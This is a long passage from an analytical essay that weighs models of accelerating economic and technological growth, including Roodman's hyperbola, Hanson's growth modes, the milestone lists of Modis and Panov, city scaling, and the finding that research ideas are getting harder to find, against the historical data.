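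On Hanson's account, a new mode could be spotted early because it would begin as a small part of the economy already growing at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Most fast-growing sectors are not early signs of a new mode, though, because they slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them.

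### How much of the record is guesswork

Both models rely on much the same kind of ancient data. The population figures come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly conceded that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky". Roodman notes that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Less closely related estimates can differ much more. The series that Kremer used as a check has twelve times as many people in 4000 BCE as his main source.

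Incomes are even less certain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated them for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His estimate of world income per person therefore falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the average European survivor richer. The only figure he had to work from before the year 1 was an assumed $400 a person in 10,000 BCE.

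Roodman took the margins of error from a database built for climate research: 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. He gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. He also recalculated B after shifting the whole series down or up, with the largest shifts for the oldest figures, and got 0.49 and 0.62. These results suggest that a general bias would not change B much. But the test moves all the old figures in the same direction, so it would not reveal the effect of one bad number in the middle of the series, such as the population in the year 1.

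### Garfinkel's case against smooth acceleration

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks such numbers cannot support a smooth curve.

Garfinkel focuses on the period between the farming and industrial revolutions, because everybody agrees that growth sped up around the second of them. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, a curve fitted to the whole period would still give a B above zero, so evidence for continuous acceleration has to come from earlier data. When Garfinkel fitted population growth from 10,000 BCE onwards and added later observations one by one, B did not differ significantly from zero until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made B significant, but mainly because of the single observation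 covering 10,000 to 5,000 BCE, when farming arrived.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because Garfinkel's margin of error for B, using data up to 1700, runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which means exponential growth, but its upper end is very close to Roodman's estimate. The pre-industrial data rule out a B of 1, the value in Kremer's model, but do little to show whether B is closer to 0 or 0.5.

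Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates, which infer population from the number of human remains, pieces of charcoal and other finds radiocarbon-dated to each period. Many show population growing rapidly when intensive farming began in a region, then levelling off or falling. That looks more like a jump than a gradual acceleration. But people who change their way of life also leave different remains, and Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that this evidence is useless for the question.

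Garfinkel also argues that growth had different causes in different periods. He thinks it depended largely on human evolution and the climate among hunter-gatherers. In farming societies it came from clearing land, spreading better crops and acquiring draught animals, and in industrial societies from science and fossil fuels. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised wages in England, where coal was cheap, and so made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Like Kremer's other critics, Garfinkel also points to China, which was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet did not industrialise first.

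### The replies from Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours the smooth account, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, and showed that they affect whether growth appears to have accelerated. If the population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates for those 10,000 years show roughly 40-fold growth, so the rate must have increased. But if the population only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, and errors in the data could explain the difference between 100-fold and 40-fold.

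Christiano thinks that without those figures, people should favor whichever account was more plausible beforehand. He prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions, and because growth rose over several centuries after 1500 instead of switching from one rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition can be slow and untidy, and that part of the rise after 1500 came from the one-off spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes.

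They also draw opposite conclusions from the long list of things that changed with industrialisation. Christiano argues that if growth depends on many separate factors, it should change gradually unless they all happen to change together. Garfinkel thinks they did change together, within a few centuries, because some of them caused others. Christiano treats Britain's lead over China as chance. In models like Roodman's, random events can easily shift a take-off by 500 years, so a country that was "nowhere near" industrialising in 1700 might still have done so by 2200.

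Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman also objected to comparing curves by eye. Any data, even the Manhattan skyline, can be described as a certain curve plus an error, because the error absorbs whatever the curve gets wrong. A claim becomes testable only when it specifies how large the errors should be and whether one error should predict the next. Unlike Garfinkel's and Hanson's alternatives, Roodman's model specifies both, which is how he could show that it fails in the nineteenth century.

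His third point was that even if growth comes in jumps, a series of exponentials can still approach a singularity. Hanson's next mode would double output in days or weeks. If another mode followed after a similar amount of growth, it would arrive soon afterwards and double output in minutes or less. Garfinkel conceded much of this. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, a natural estimate of the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, though lower than the hyperbola implies.

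Nobody in the exchange made the main comparison, which is to fit the smooth model and a model with jumps and random shocks to the same data. Roodman's statistical tests reject constant exponential growth over the whole 12,000 years, but few people defend that view. Christiano expected the smooth model to fit better for China, the region with the best early records. The two accounts are about equally well supported for the centuries before 1700, and a jump fits better after 1700.

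### What each account implies now

The accounts differ most over the present growth rate and over what should follow it.

| Account | Growth around 2020 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | about 7% a year | explosion, with a median date of 2047 |
| Roodman's model, adjusted by Davidson to actual growth | 2% or 3.5% a year | growth of 30% a year by about 2110 or later, or by about 2075 |
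| Hanson's preferred model | about 5.5% a year | a jump to doubling every week or two, possibly this century |
| Garfinkel's one-off transition | whatever rate industry allows | no built-in acceleration, but another jump is possible |

Davidson's adjustment shows how much the date in Roodman's model depends on its wrong starting point. The growth rate must double 1.8 times to rise from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. The model starts at 7%, so it skips the first 1.8 doublings, which take longest because the economy is still growing slowly. Without the adjustment, the median date for 30% growth is 2043. Davidson warns that his corrections may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. He also doubts that the old trend still applies, now that more output no longer leads to more people, though like Alexander he thinks AI could restore the feedback.

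The "two centuries of steady growth" that critics cite against the hyperbola refers to income per person in the richest countries, such as the United States, where it has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. The growth rate of world output kept rising until around 1960, as population grew faster and more countries industrialised, so only the last six decades or so are clear evidence against acceleration in world output.

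In the smooth account, the economy's size drives its growth, so time is better measured in doublings of output than in years. GWP has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE. Nearly seven of those doublings have come since 1820 and about three since 1960, though the six decades since 1960 are only half a per cent of the whole period. With B at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, but it fell. People who believe in smooth acceleration therefore have more reason than anyone to take the recent record seriously. Christiano does. He sums up what history implies about a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and now gives stagnation a higher probability than the long-run pattern alone would suggest.

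In Hanson's account, the same decades are much weaker evidence against another jump, because growth is steady within each growth mode. Farming societies doubled their output seven or eight times before industry took over, and a forecaster who trusted the steady trend would have been right for thousands of years and then badly wrong. The weakness of this argument is that no amount of steady growth could count against another jump.

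Growth between the jumps may not even be exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. His model suggests that productivity in the distant past followed straight lines that became steeper at a few points. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion about modern growth with different statistical methods. If they are right, productivity's percentage growth rate falls between jumps, so a slowdown like the recent one is normal and does not show that the jumps are over.

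Whichever account is right, another acceleration would probably show up in one part of the economy before it showed up in total output. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of world output, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. While it was still 1% of output, it would add only about half a point, well within the normal year-to-year variation in world growth.

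## Milestones and cycles that come closer together

Roodman's point that jumps in growth could themselves converge on a singularity is central to several other theories. They accept that history moves in steps or cycles, and claim that these keep getting shorter. Their evidence is mostly a list of dates, so its strength depends heavily on how the dates were chosen.

### Twenty-seven milestones

Some of Kurzweil's best-known charts plot how long ago each milestone in a series happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line. One chart uses a list by Theodore Modis, who draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. The list has 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995.

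Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the list using a method from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He divided 1 by each gap, which turns a wait of 125 years into a rate of 0.008 milestones a year. He then looked for the hyperbola that fits these rates best, and found

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. According to this formula, the wait after any milestone is a little under half the time left until 2029. The table compares some of the waits in Modis's list with those the formula gives.

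| Milestone | Wait in Modis's list, years | Wait from the formula, years |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| First mammals, 210 million years ago | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools, 2.2 million years ago | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 | 124 |
| Transistor and structure of DNA, 1950 | 45 | 38 |

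The formula is typically off by about a fifth, a small error for waits that range from 45 years to 6 billion years. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that an exponential curve fits it badly and would have no end date.

Panov had compiled his own list, running from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. It gives almost the same curve, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and a singularity in 2027. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's list, and they had no sources in common. Many of their events also differ. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, with few dates in common. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their events. He began to take the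 lists seriously only when he found that the two curves were nearly identical and ended within two years of von Foerster's date for population.

### How a list produces a straight line

Suppose someone picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million and so on. Every gap is then 90% of the time since the earlier event, so the inverse of the gaps follows a perfect hyperbola that ends at the present day, whatever the events are. Choosing events evenly along a logarithmic timeline is enough to produce Korotayev's result.

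People who write about the whole of history know more about recent times and tend to divide them more finely, while lumping early changes together. Modis's entry for 430 million years ago includes the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects and reptiles, which appeared over some 200 million years. His entry for 1950 combines the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik, any of which another author might have listed separately. The dates are also rough. Modis puts the extinction of the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, whereas Panov gives the accepted figure of 66 million.

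The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any list covering such a range would fit well. If 27 events fell at random along a logarithmic timeline of this length, a hyperbola would account for about 97% of the variation on average. The real lists are more regular than random ones, which could reflect a law of nature or authors spacing their entries evenly. Modis and Panov worked independently, so neither copied the other, but they could still have shared the habit of dividing the recent past more finely.

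The billions of years of data also do little to fix the date of the singularity. Moving it from 2029 to 2129 would change the predicted wait after the invention of agriculture by less than 1%. Only the last few entries in a list make a difference between such dates, and because each author ends his list near his own time, the curve is bound to end within a few decades of that time. Panov himself used a different method on his list and got 2004.

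As a further argument for the human era, Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's transitions and the next, while the gaps shrank by a similar factor. This fits Kremer's account, in which more people would mean faster innovation, but it adds little independent support. Population was itself growing roughly along a hyperbola that ended at about the same date, so any list whose gaps shrink in proportion to the time left would show the same match.

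### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that the old pattern of acceleration is ending, not that progress will explode, and he expects change to slow down over the long run afterwards. He compares this to population, which stopped growing hyperbolically decades before its predicted singularity. He thinks technology has already begun to slow in the same way. Modis similarly places the midpoint of an S-curve around 2000, when milestones came fastest.

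The milestone lists stop in the 1990s, so they can't show whether technology has followed the same course since then. If the formula still held, milestones as important as the Industrial Revolution would have arrived in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could match most of those dates to advances in AI, and a sceptic could reply that none of these advances ranks with the invention of writing. No one can show that either is wrong without a rule for what counts as a milestone.

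### Growth by recombination

A theory of why innovations speed up would make the curve more credible. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive such a theory from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from existing. New things arise by combining old ones, as a printing press combines a screw press, ink and movable type.

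Each new item roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten items can form 1,023, counting single items, and eleven can form 2,047. Most combinations are useless, and large ones are harder to realise, so Bellina and colleagues weight a combination of i items by α^i, where α is less than 1. The weighted total for M items is (1 + α)^M − 1, so each new item multiplies the pace of innovation by about 1 + α. When they fit the model to the lists, α is 0.67 for Modis and 0.84 for Panov, which means each milestone raises the pace by about 67% on Modis's list and 84% on Panov's.

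This leads directly to a hyperbola. If r is the number of milestones per year, then r milestones arrive each year and each raises r by the same percentage. The yearly increase in r is therefore proportional to r times r:

dr/dt = β·r², with β = ln(1 + α)

The solution has the same form as Korotayev's formula. The derivation shows that recombination could have produced the curve, but not that it did, because a tendency to choose evenly spaced events would also produce it.

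Bellina and colleagues also object to Korotayev's comparison of the milestone lists with population growth. Total population follows a hyperbola, but in the milestone lists only the rate of new milestones does, and their total number grows much more slowly. They conclude that the two curves come from different processes, despite their similar equations and dates.

Bellina and colleagues' estimates show that the data only loosely determine when a singularity would happen. They got 2016, give or take three years, from Panov's list of milestones, but Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. They got 2058, give or take 18 years, from Modis's list, but they mistakenly counted his dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, which puts the internet milestone in 2015. Correcting this moves the singularity to about 2038.

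### Does the infinity disappear?

Bellina and colleagues argue that the infinity in these equations comes from treating time as continuous, whereas real innovations arrive one at a time. In a model that moves forward in separate steps, the number of items is always finite, however many steps are taken. They illustrate this with Modis's list. Using their dates, the next milestone comes in 2045 and the following one in 2065, after the supposed singularity of 2058.

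The illustration doesn't work, because each step lasts only until the next milestone. The waits of 30 and 20 years would be followed by waits of 13, 9, 6 and so on, each about two thirds of the one before, and the milestones would converge around 2103. This version of the model only postpones the singularity, by about 45 years.

Steps of a fixed length remove the infinity, but the growth is still almost as extreme. If α is 0.67 and the pace has reached one milestone a year, yearly steps raise it to 1.7, 3.9 and 29 a year, and then to about 100 million in the fourth year. The objection to continuous time is therefore valid against literal infinity, but it gives no reason to expect a mild outcome. Such a reason could only come from outside the model, such as a shortage of resources or of people to try out the combinations, and Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that they left such limits out.

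The patent results are more informative, because a patent office records every patent and nobody has to decide which ones matter. American patents carry codes for the technologies they combine. The number of patents rose especially fast from 1800 until about 1860, then grew exponentially. The number of distinct codes rose linearly until about 1980. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes, as the recombination model predicts, and doubles with roughly every 16,600 new codes. By 2020 there were about 160,000 codes, and in the model each additional code brings about 821 more patents.

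Patented inventions recombined existing technologies without producing a singularity, because new combinations did not add to the ingredients fast enough. In the milestone model, every product immediately becomes an ingredient for the next, so innovation accelerates towards a singularity. The patent model instead separates products from ingredients, which arrive at a steady rate. Showing that innovation is running away would therefore require evidence that inventions produce new ingredients at an accelerating rate. The patent record doesn't provide it, but patent codes are an imperfect measure because officials decide when a technology gets its own code.

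### Production revolutions

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, organise the last 40,000 years into very long cycles rather than a sequence of separate events, as milestone lists do. Each cycle belongs to a "production principle", their term for a basic way of making a living, and has six phases. A new kind of production appears in a few places, spreads, and reaches an advanced form. It then expands to most regions, dominates the world economy, and finally produces the first elements of its successor.

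In the farming cycle, for example, people began to cultivate crops around 8000 BCE. Farming spread to new centres, and then the first states arose, with ploughs and irrigation. Iron tools and intensive farming came next, followed by the ancient empires and their successors. Finally, trade and towns grew in the Middle Ages, which prepared the way for industry. Grinin and colleagues start the industrial cycle as early as 1430, with printing, ocean navigation and water-powered machinery.

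| Production principle | Dates | Length of the six phases, years |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 38,000–8000 BCE | 10,000; 8,000; 5,000; 3,000; 2,500; 1,500 |
| Crafts and farming | 8000 BCE–1430 CE | 2,700; 2,300; 1,500; 1,300; 1,000; 630 |
| Trade and industry | 1430–1955 | 170; 130; 100; 60; 39; 26 |
| Science and cybernetics | 1955–2090 | 40; then, as forecasts, 35; 25; 15; 10; 10 |

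The phases have similar proportions in every cycle. The first takes up 29% to 33% of the cycle, and the first three together take up 69% to 77%. Grinin and colleagues think this consistency cannot be an accident, and they use it to forecast the remaining phases of the present cycle.

They then use the method from the milestone lists, dividing 1 by the length of each phase to get a rate. The rates rise along a rough hyperbola, with setbacks when a new cycle begins. Phases lengthened from 1,500 to 2,700 years at the start of farming and from 26 to 40 years after 1955. But they shortened from 630 to 170 years at the start of the industrial cycle, so only two of the three changes of system show the expected slowdown.

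Fitting a hyperbola to the observed phases gives a singularity date of 2018. Adding four phases that Grinin and colleagues forecast moves the date to 2106. The hyperbola accounts for 98% of the variation in both cases, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either date. The 88-year difference comes entirely from assumptions about future phases.

They prefer 2106 as the date of the singularity and, like Korotayev, expect technological change to slow around then rather than become infinitely fast. They say technology has progressed more slowly since the 1990s and will accelerate again from the 2030s, beginning in medicine. They expect ageing populations to drive this acceleration because older people need treatment and own large pension funds, and because employers will be short of workers. By the end of the century, they expect ageing to slow innovation by making societies more conservative.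 The rapid progress of AI in the 2020s fits this forecast poorly, since it came during a supposedly slow phase and started in software rather than medicine.

The regular proportions are also less impressive given how the dates were chosen. According to a footnote, many of the early ones are "rounded up or down for the calculation's goal". Grinin and colleagues place the beginning of farming 10,000 years ago, but note that archaeologists often date it to between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago. If they had chosen 12,000, the last phase of the hunting cycle, which starts 11,500 years ago, would have disappeared. The scheme is a reasonable way to arrange economic history, but as a measurement of its speed it has the same weakness as the milestone lists, because the people who propose the pattern also choose the boundaries.

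### Oscillations that speed up

Physicists have also looked for accelerating cycles in ordinary statistics, which don't require anyone to choose events. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted accelerating curves to world population, world output and share prices. They added oscillations leading up to the singularity, each shorter than the last by a constant factor. Sornette had already used such oscillations to study cracking materials and stock-market bubbles, in which setbacks come closer together before a break.

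In their formula, the distance to the critical date is T = t_c − t, and population follows

p = A + T^z·[B + C·cos(ω·ln T + φ)]

The exponent z is negative, so population rises without limit as T, the time remaining until the critical date, falls to zero. The cosine depends on the logarithm of T, so T shrinks by the same factor over each oscillation. For population, this factor is about 2.7, and each oscillation is shorter than the one before by the same factor. With a critical date of 2056, the oscillations last roughly 1,300, 480, 180 and 65 years. Kondratiev waves, by contrast, are supposed to keep about the same length.

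The oscillating curve's average error is about a quarter of the smooth curve's. Johansen and Sornette combined the results from several versions of the population series into a date of 2052, give or take 10 years. Their best fit to the Dow Jones share index since 1790 gives 2053. They regard the agreement as a sign that population, technology and capital drive one another. Their equations show how feedbacks that are each too weak to produce a singularity can produce one together. For example, if a 1% increase in technology speeds up research by 0.6%, technology alone will not reach a singularity. Technology and capital together will reach one if a 1% increase in capital also speeds up research by 0.6% and capital grows out of the output that technology makes possible.

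But very few oscillations support the date. The population series have between 15 and 19 data points each and cover only about 2.3 to 3.6 oscillations. The first oscillation, which runs from the year 0 to about 1300, contains three data points, for the years 0, 1000 and 1250. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can easily fit such a short series closely. Johansen and Sornette say that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so some of the swings may come from the models rather than from real changes in population.

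The margin of ten years is also misleading, because it is only the spread of dates from seven overlapping versions of one population series. Johansen and Sornette left out an eighth version, with data up to 1970, which gave 2034. Data up to 1980 or 1990 gave 2043, data up to 1998 gave 2056, and adding a figure for 1999 gave 2062. The predicted date moved later as new data were added, as one would expect if population growth was already slowing.

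Fits to the share index leave the critical date even more open. Five fits met the conditions that Johansen and Sornette set, with critical dates of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. The fits for 2053 and 2046 are almost equally good, with errors of 0.23582 and 0.23584. Their preferred curve projected that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, and in 2026 it was still far below 100,000.

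A separate study of economic crises since the Neolithic, by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou, gives a critical date of 2080, give or take 30 years. This is compatible with the date from the population analysis, but the intervals shrink at very different rates. Each interval between crises is shorter than the one before by a factor of 1.32, compared with about 2.7 for population. Because of this difference, the two results provide little support for each other.

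### Cities and the treadmill of innovation

The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues came to the idea of accelerating cycles by studying the economics of cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) found that many products of social life, including wages, patents, disease and crime, grow faster than a city's population. Total output is roughly proportional to N^β, where N is the population and β is about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 15% more per person. Roads and cables grow more slowly than the population because residents share them.

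The growth equation follows from a simple budget. Let output be Y₀·N^β. Keeping each resident costs R, and adding a new one costs E. If the city spends everything it produces on these two purposes,

Y₀·N^β = R·N + E·dN/dt

and rearranging this gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output, and the city stops growing at a fixed size. If β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and output initially exceeds upkeep, the surplus per resident rises as the city grows, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date. Apart from the upkeep term, the model is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of β − 1.

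No city can obtain infinite resources, so one that stays on this curve must eventually run short and stagnate or collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that it can escape through a major innovation, which changes the terms of the equation and starts a new curve. But that curve has a singularity of its own. Ignoring upkeep, the time until it arrives is

E/((β − 1)·Y₀·N^(β−1))

Since N is in the denominator, the interval is shorter for a larger city. With β at 1.2, doubling the population shortens it by 13%, and a tenfold increase shortens it by 37%. Continued growth therefore requires major innovations to come more and more often.

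Whether the cycles come closer together depends on what the innovations do. An innovation can postpone the singularity only by changing the terms of the equation, for instance by raising the cost of each new resident relative to output. If that relative cost rises by more than 15% while the city doubles in size, the next interval is longer than the last. This is quite possible, because richer societies spend more on housing and educating each person.

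Wong and Bartlett (2022) extend the argument to whole civilisations in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single connected city. Such a city would eventually need innovations faster than people could produce them, and it would collapse unless it gave up growth first. They offer this as a reason why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations.

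They also claim that with β between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in principle survive forever by innovating in time, because the intervals add up to infinity. This appears to assume that population grows by the same number of people in each cycle. If population instead doubles each cycle and β is 1.2, each interval is 87% as long as the one before, and all of them together last less than eight times as long as the first. If the growth equation is right, their argument therefore leads to a bleaker conclusion than the one they present.

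### Disputes over city scaling

The value of β comes from comparing different cities at one time, but the growth equation uses it to describe one city over many years. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) disputes this use. London may be more productive than smaller British cities because it is the capital and attracts highly paid industries, and another city that grew to the same size would not necessarily gain those advantages.

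The exponent also depends on how researchers collect the data. Tan (2016), in *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City*, notes that the exponent is consistent across cities only if their boundaries match the areas that function as cities. If a boundary leaves out the suburbs, for example, the data include commuters' output but leave them out of the population. For British patents, *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) reports an exponent of 1.13 in one dataset and 0.99 in a more restricted one. The difference matters because the runaway requires an exponent above 1, though patents are only one kind of output.

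Even if larger cities are more productive per person, a power law may be the wrong description. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers a law in which output per person rises with the logarithm of population. Growth then follows a double exponential, which accelerates but never reaches a singularity. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on which law is correct, and the two are very hard to tell apart. Suppose output per person doubles between cities of 100,000 and cities of 10 million. In a city of a million, it would be 41% higher than in the smallest cities under the power law and 50% higher under the logarithmic one. Cities of the same size often differ by more than the gap between these two predictions.

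Under the logarithmic law, larger cities still accelerate sooner, so change can speed up without becoming infinite. But both versions assume that a city turns its surplus into more residents. World population no longer responds to wealth in that way, and a rich city can keep growing by attracting people from elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

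## Why growth in rich countries has stayed steady while research gets harder

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, so Americans are now roughly twenty times as rich as they were in the 1870s. This steady rate is hard to explain with theories of acceleration. If larger economies innovate faster, growth should have sped up as output and the number of inventors rose. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, a twentyfold increase in the size of the economy would have made the growth rate about five times as high.

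Many growth economists think growth in rich countries hasn't sped up because research gets harder over time. Charles Jones developed this idea into a theory called semi-endogenous growth in the 1990s, and reviews it in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). In this theory, growth comes from research, but each percentage gain takes more research than the last. Steady growth therefore needs a steadily growing number of researchers.

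### An equation for new ideas

Let A be the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity they make possible, and R the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, since two teams racing towards the same discovery produce less than twice as much as one. The exponent β, which has nothing to do with the β for cities, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps productivity growing at a constant rate for ever, and adding researchers raises that rate permanently. Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth, which later won him a Nobel Prize, has this property.

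If β is above zero, the growth rate stays constant only when R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of a power is its exponent times the growth rate of the base, so

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

Jones multiplies λ/β by a measure of how much ideas raise output to get γ, which he takes to be about one third. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so in the long run income per person grows at γ times the rate of population growth. Kremer's equation for research has the same form, but with λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, so 1% population growth produces 2% technological growth. With Jones's γ, 1% population growth raises income per person by only 0.33%.

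The table shows what this means for an economy with λ = 1 and β = 3. At the start, its research force is growing by 3% a year and its technology by 1%. The three rows show what happens if the research force then keeps growing, stops growing or begins to shrink.

| Research force from year 0 | Technological growth in year 33 | In year 100 | Technology in year 100, with year 0 as 1 | Eventual level |
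|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows 3% a year | 1% | 1% | 2.7 | no limit |
| stays the same size | 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.59 | no limit, but ever slower growth |
| shrinks 1% a year | 0.39% | 0.13% | 1.43 | 1.59 |

With a constant number of researchers, technology takes about 230 years to double and nearly 1,900 more to double again. A one-time expansion of research raises growth only temporarily. If the research force suddenly doubled and then went back to growing by 3% a year, technological growth would jump from 1% to 2%, then take about 14 years to fall halfway back. Technology would end up 26% higher than without the doubling. If β were 0.2 instead of 3, growth would take about 200 years to fall halfway back, so in practice a temporary boost can look permanent.

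### Where the 2% came from

Jones thinks most American growth since the 1950s came from such temporary boosts.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of workers in research | 0.7 | the share cannot exceed 100% |
| More education | 0.5 | years of schooling have levelled off since the 1990s |
| Talent and other resources going to better uses | 0.3 | gains end when nothing is misplaced |
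| Population growth | 0.3 | lasts as long as the population grows |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | the share cannot exceed 100% |

In this theory, only population growth can raise income indefinitely, and it supplies 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth. If the other sources ran out and nothing replaced them, growth would fall to about 0.3% a year. Some of them are already weakening. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In a wider group that includes China, growth in researcher numbers slowed much less, from 3.2% to 3.0%, though Jones is unsure how much Chinese research was catching up with existing technology.

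Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that γ is one third, and the split between population growth and the rising research share follows from that. The estimate for better use of resources is also uncertain. More importantly, the theory doesn't explain why several temporary boosts should add up to about 2% growth a year for 150 years.

Growth was less steady than the average suggests, though. According to the economist Robert Gordon's 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, output per person grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, by 2.4% from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.8% from 1970 to 2014. Growth sped up and then slowed again, with no lasting acceleration.

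### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is zero. They divided the growth rate of productivity, or of a narrower measure such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay would not be counted as more research. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant.

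Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research at the end of that period as at the beginning. For corn, research productivity halved about once a decade between 1969 and 2009. For heart disease and various cancers, they counted the years of life saved by falling death rates. The number of years saved per researcher fell in every case, by factors of 1.2 to 25.

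Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

These declines imply very different values of β. Chip research got harder, but β for Moore's law is only about 0.2, because the 18-fold increase in research accompanied a millionfold increase in transistors. β is about 3 for the whole economy and between 6 and 7 for corn and soybeans. If λ is 1, a research force that grows by 1% a year can sustain 5% annual growth when β is 0.2, but only 0.33% when β is 3.

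### What counts as an idea

The results depend on what counts as one unit of progress. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, chip researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching units. Bloom's team measures medical progress in added years of life but crop progress in percentages, even though crop yields have grown in a straight line.

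That is a fair criticism of the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. The criticism matters less for the singularity hypothesis, which is about percentage growth. If a field gains the same absolute amount each year, its percentage growth falls, whether or not we call this a shortage of ideas.

Productivity figures are also a poor record of invention. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970.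 Recessions, regulation and badly run firms can lower total factor productivity even when technology improves.

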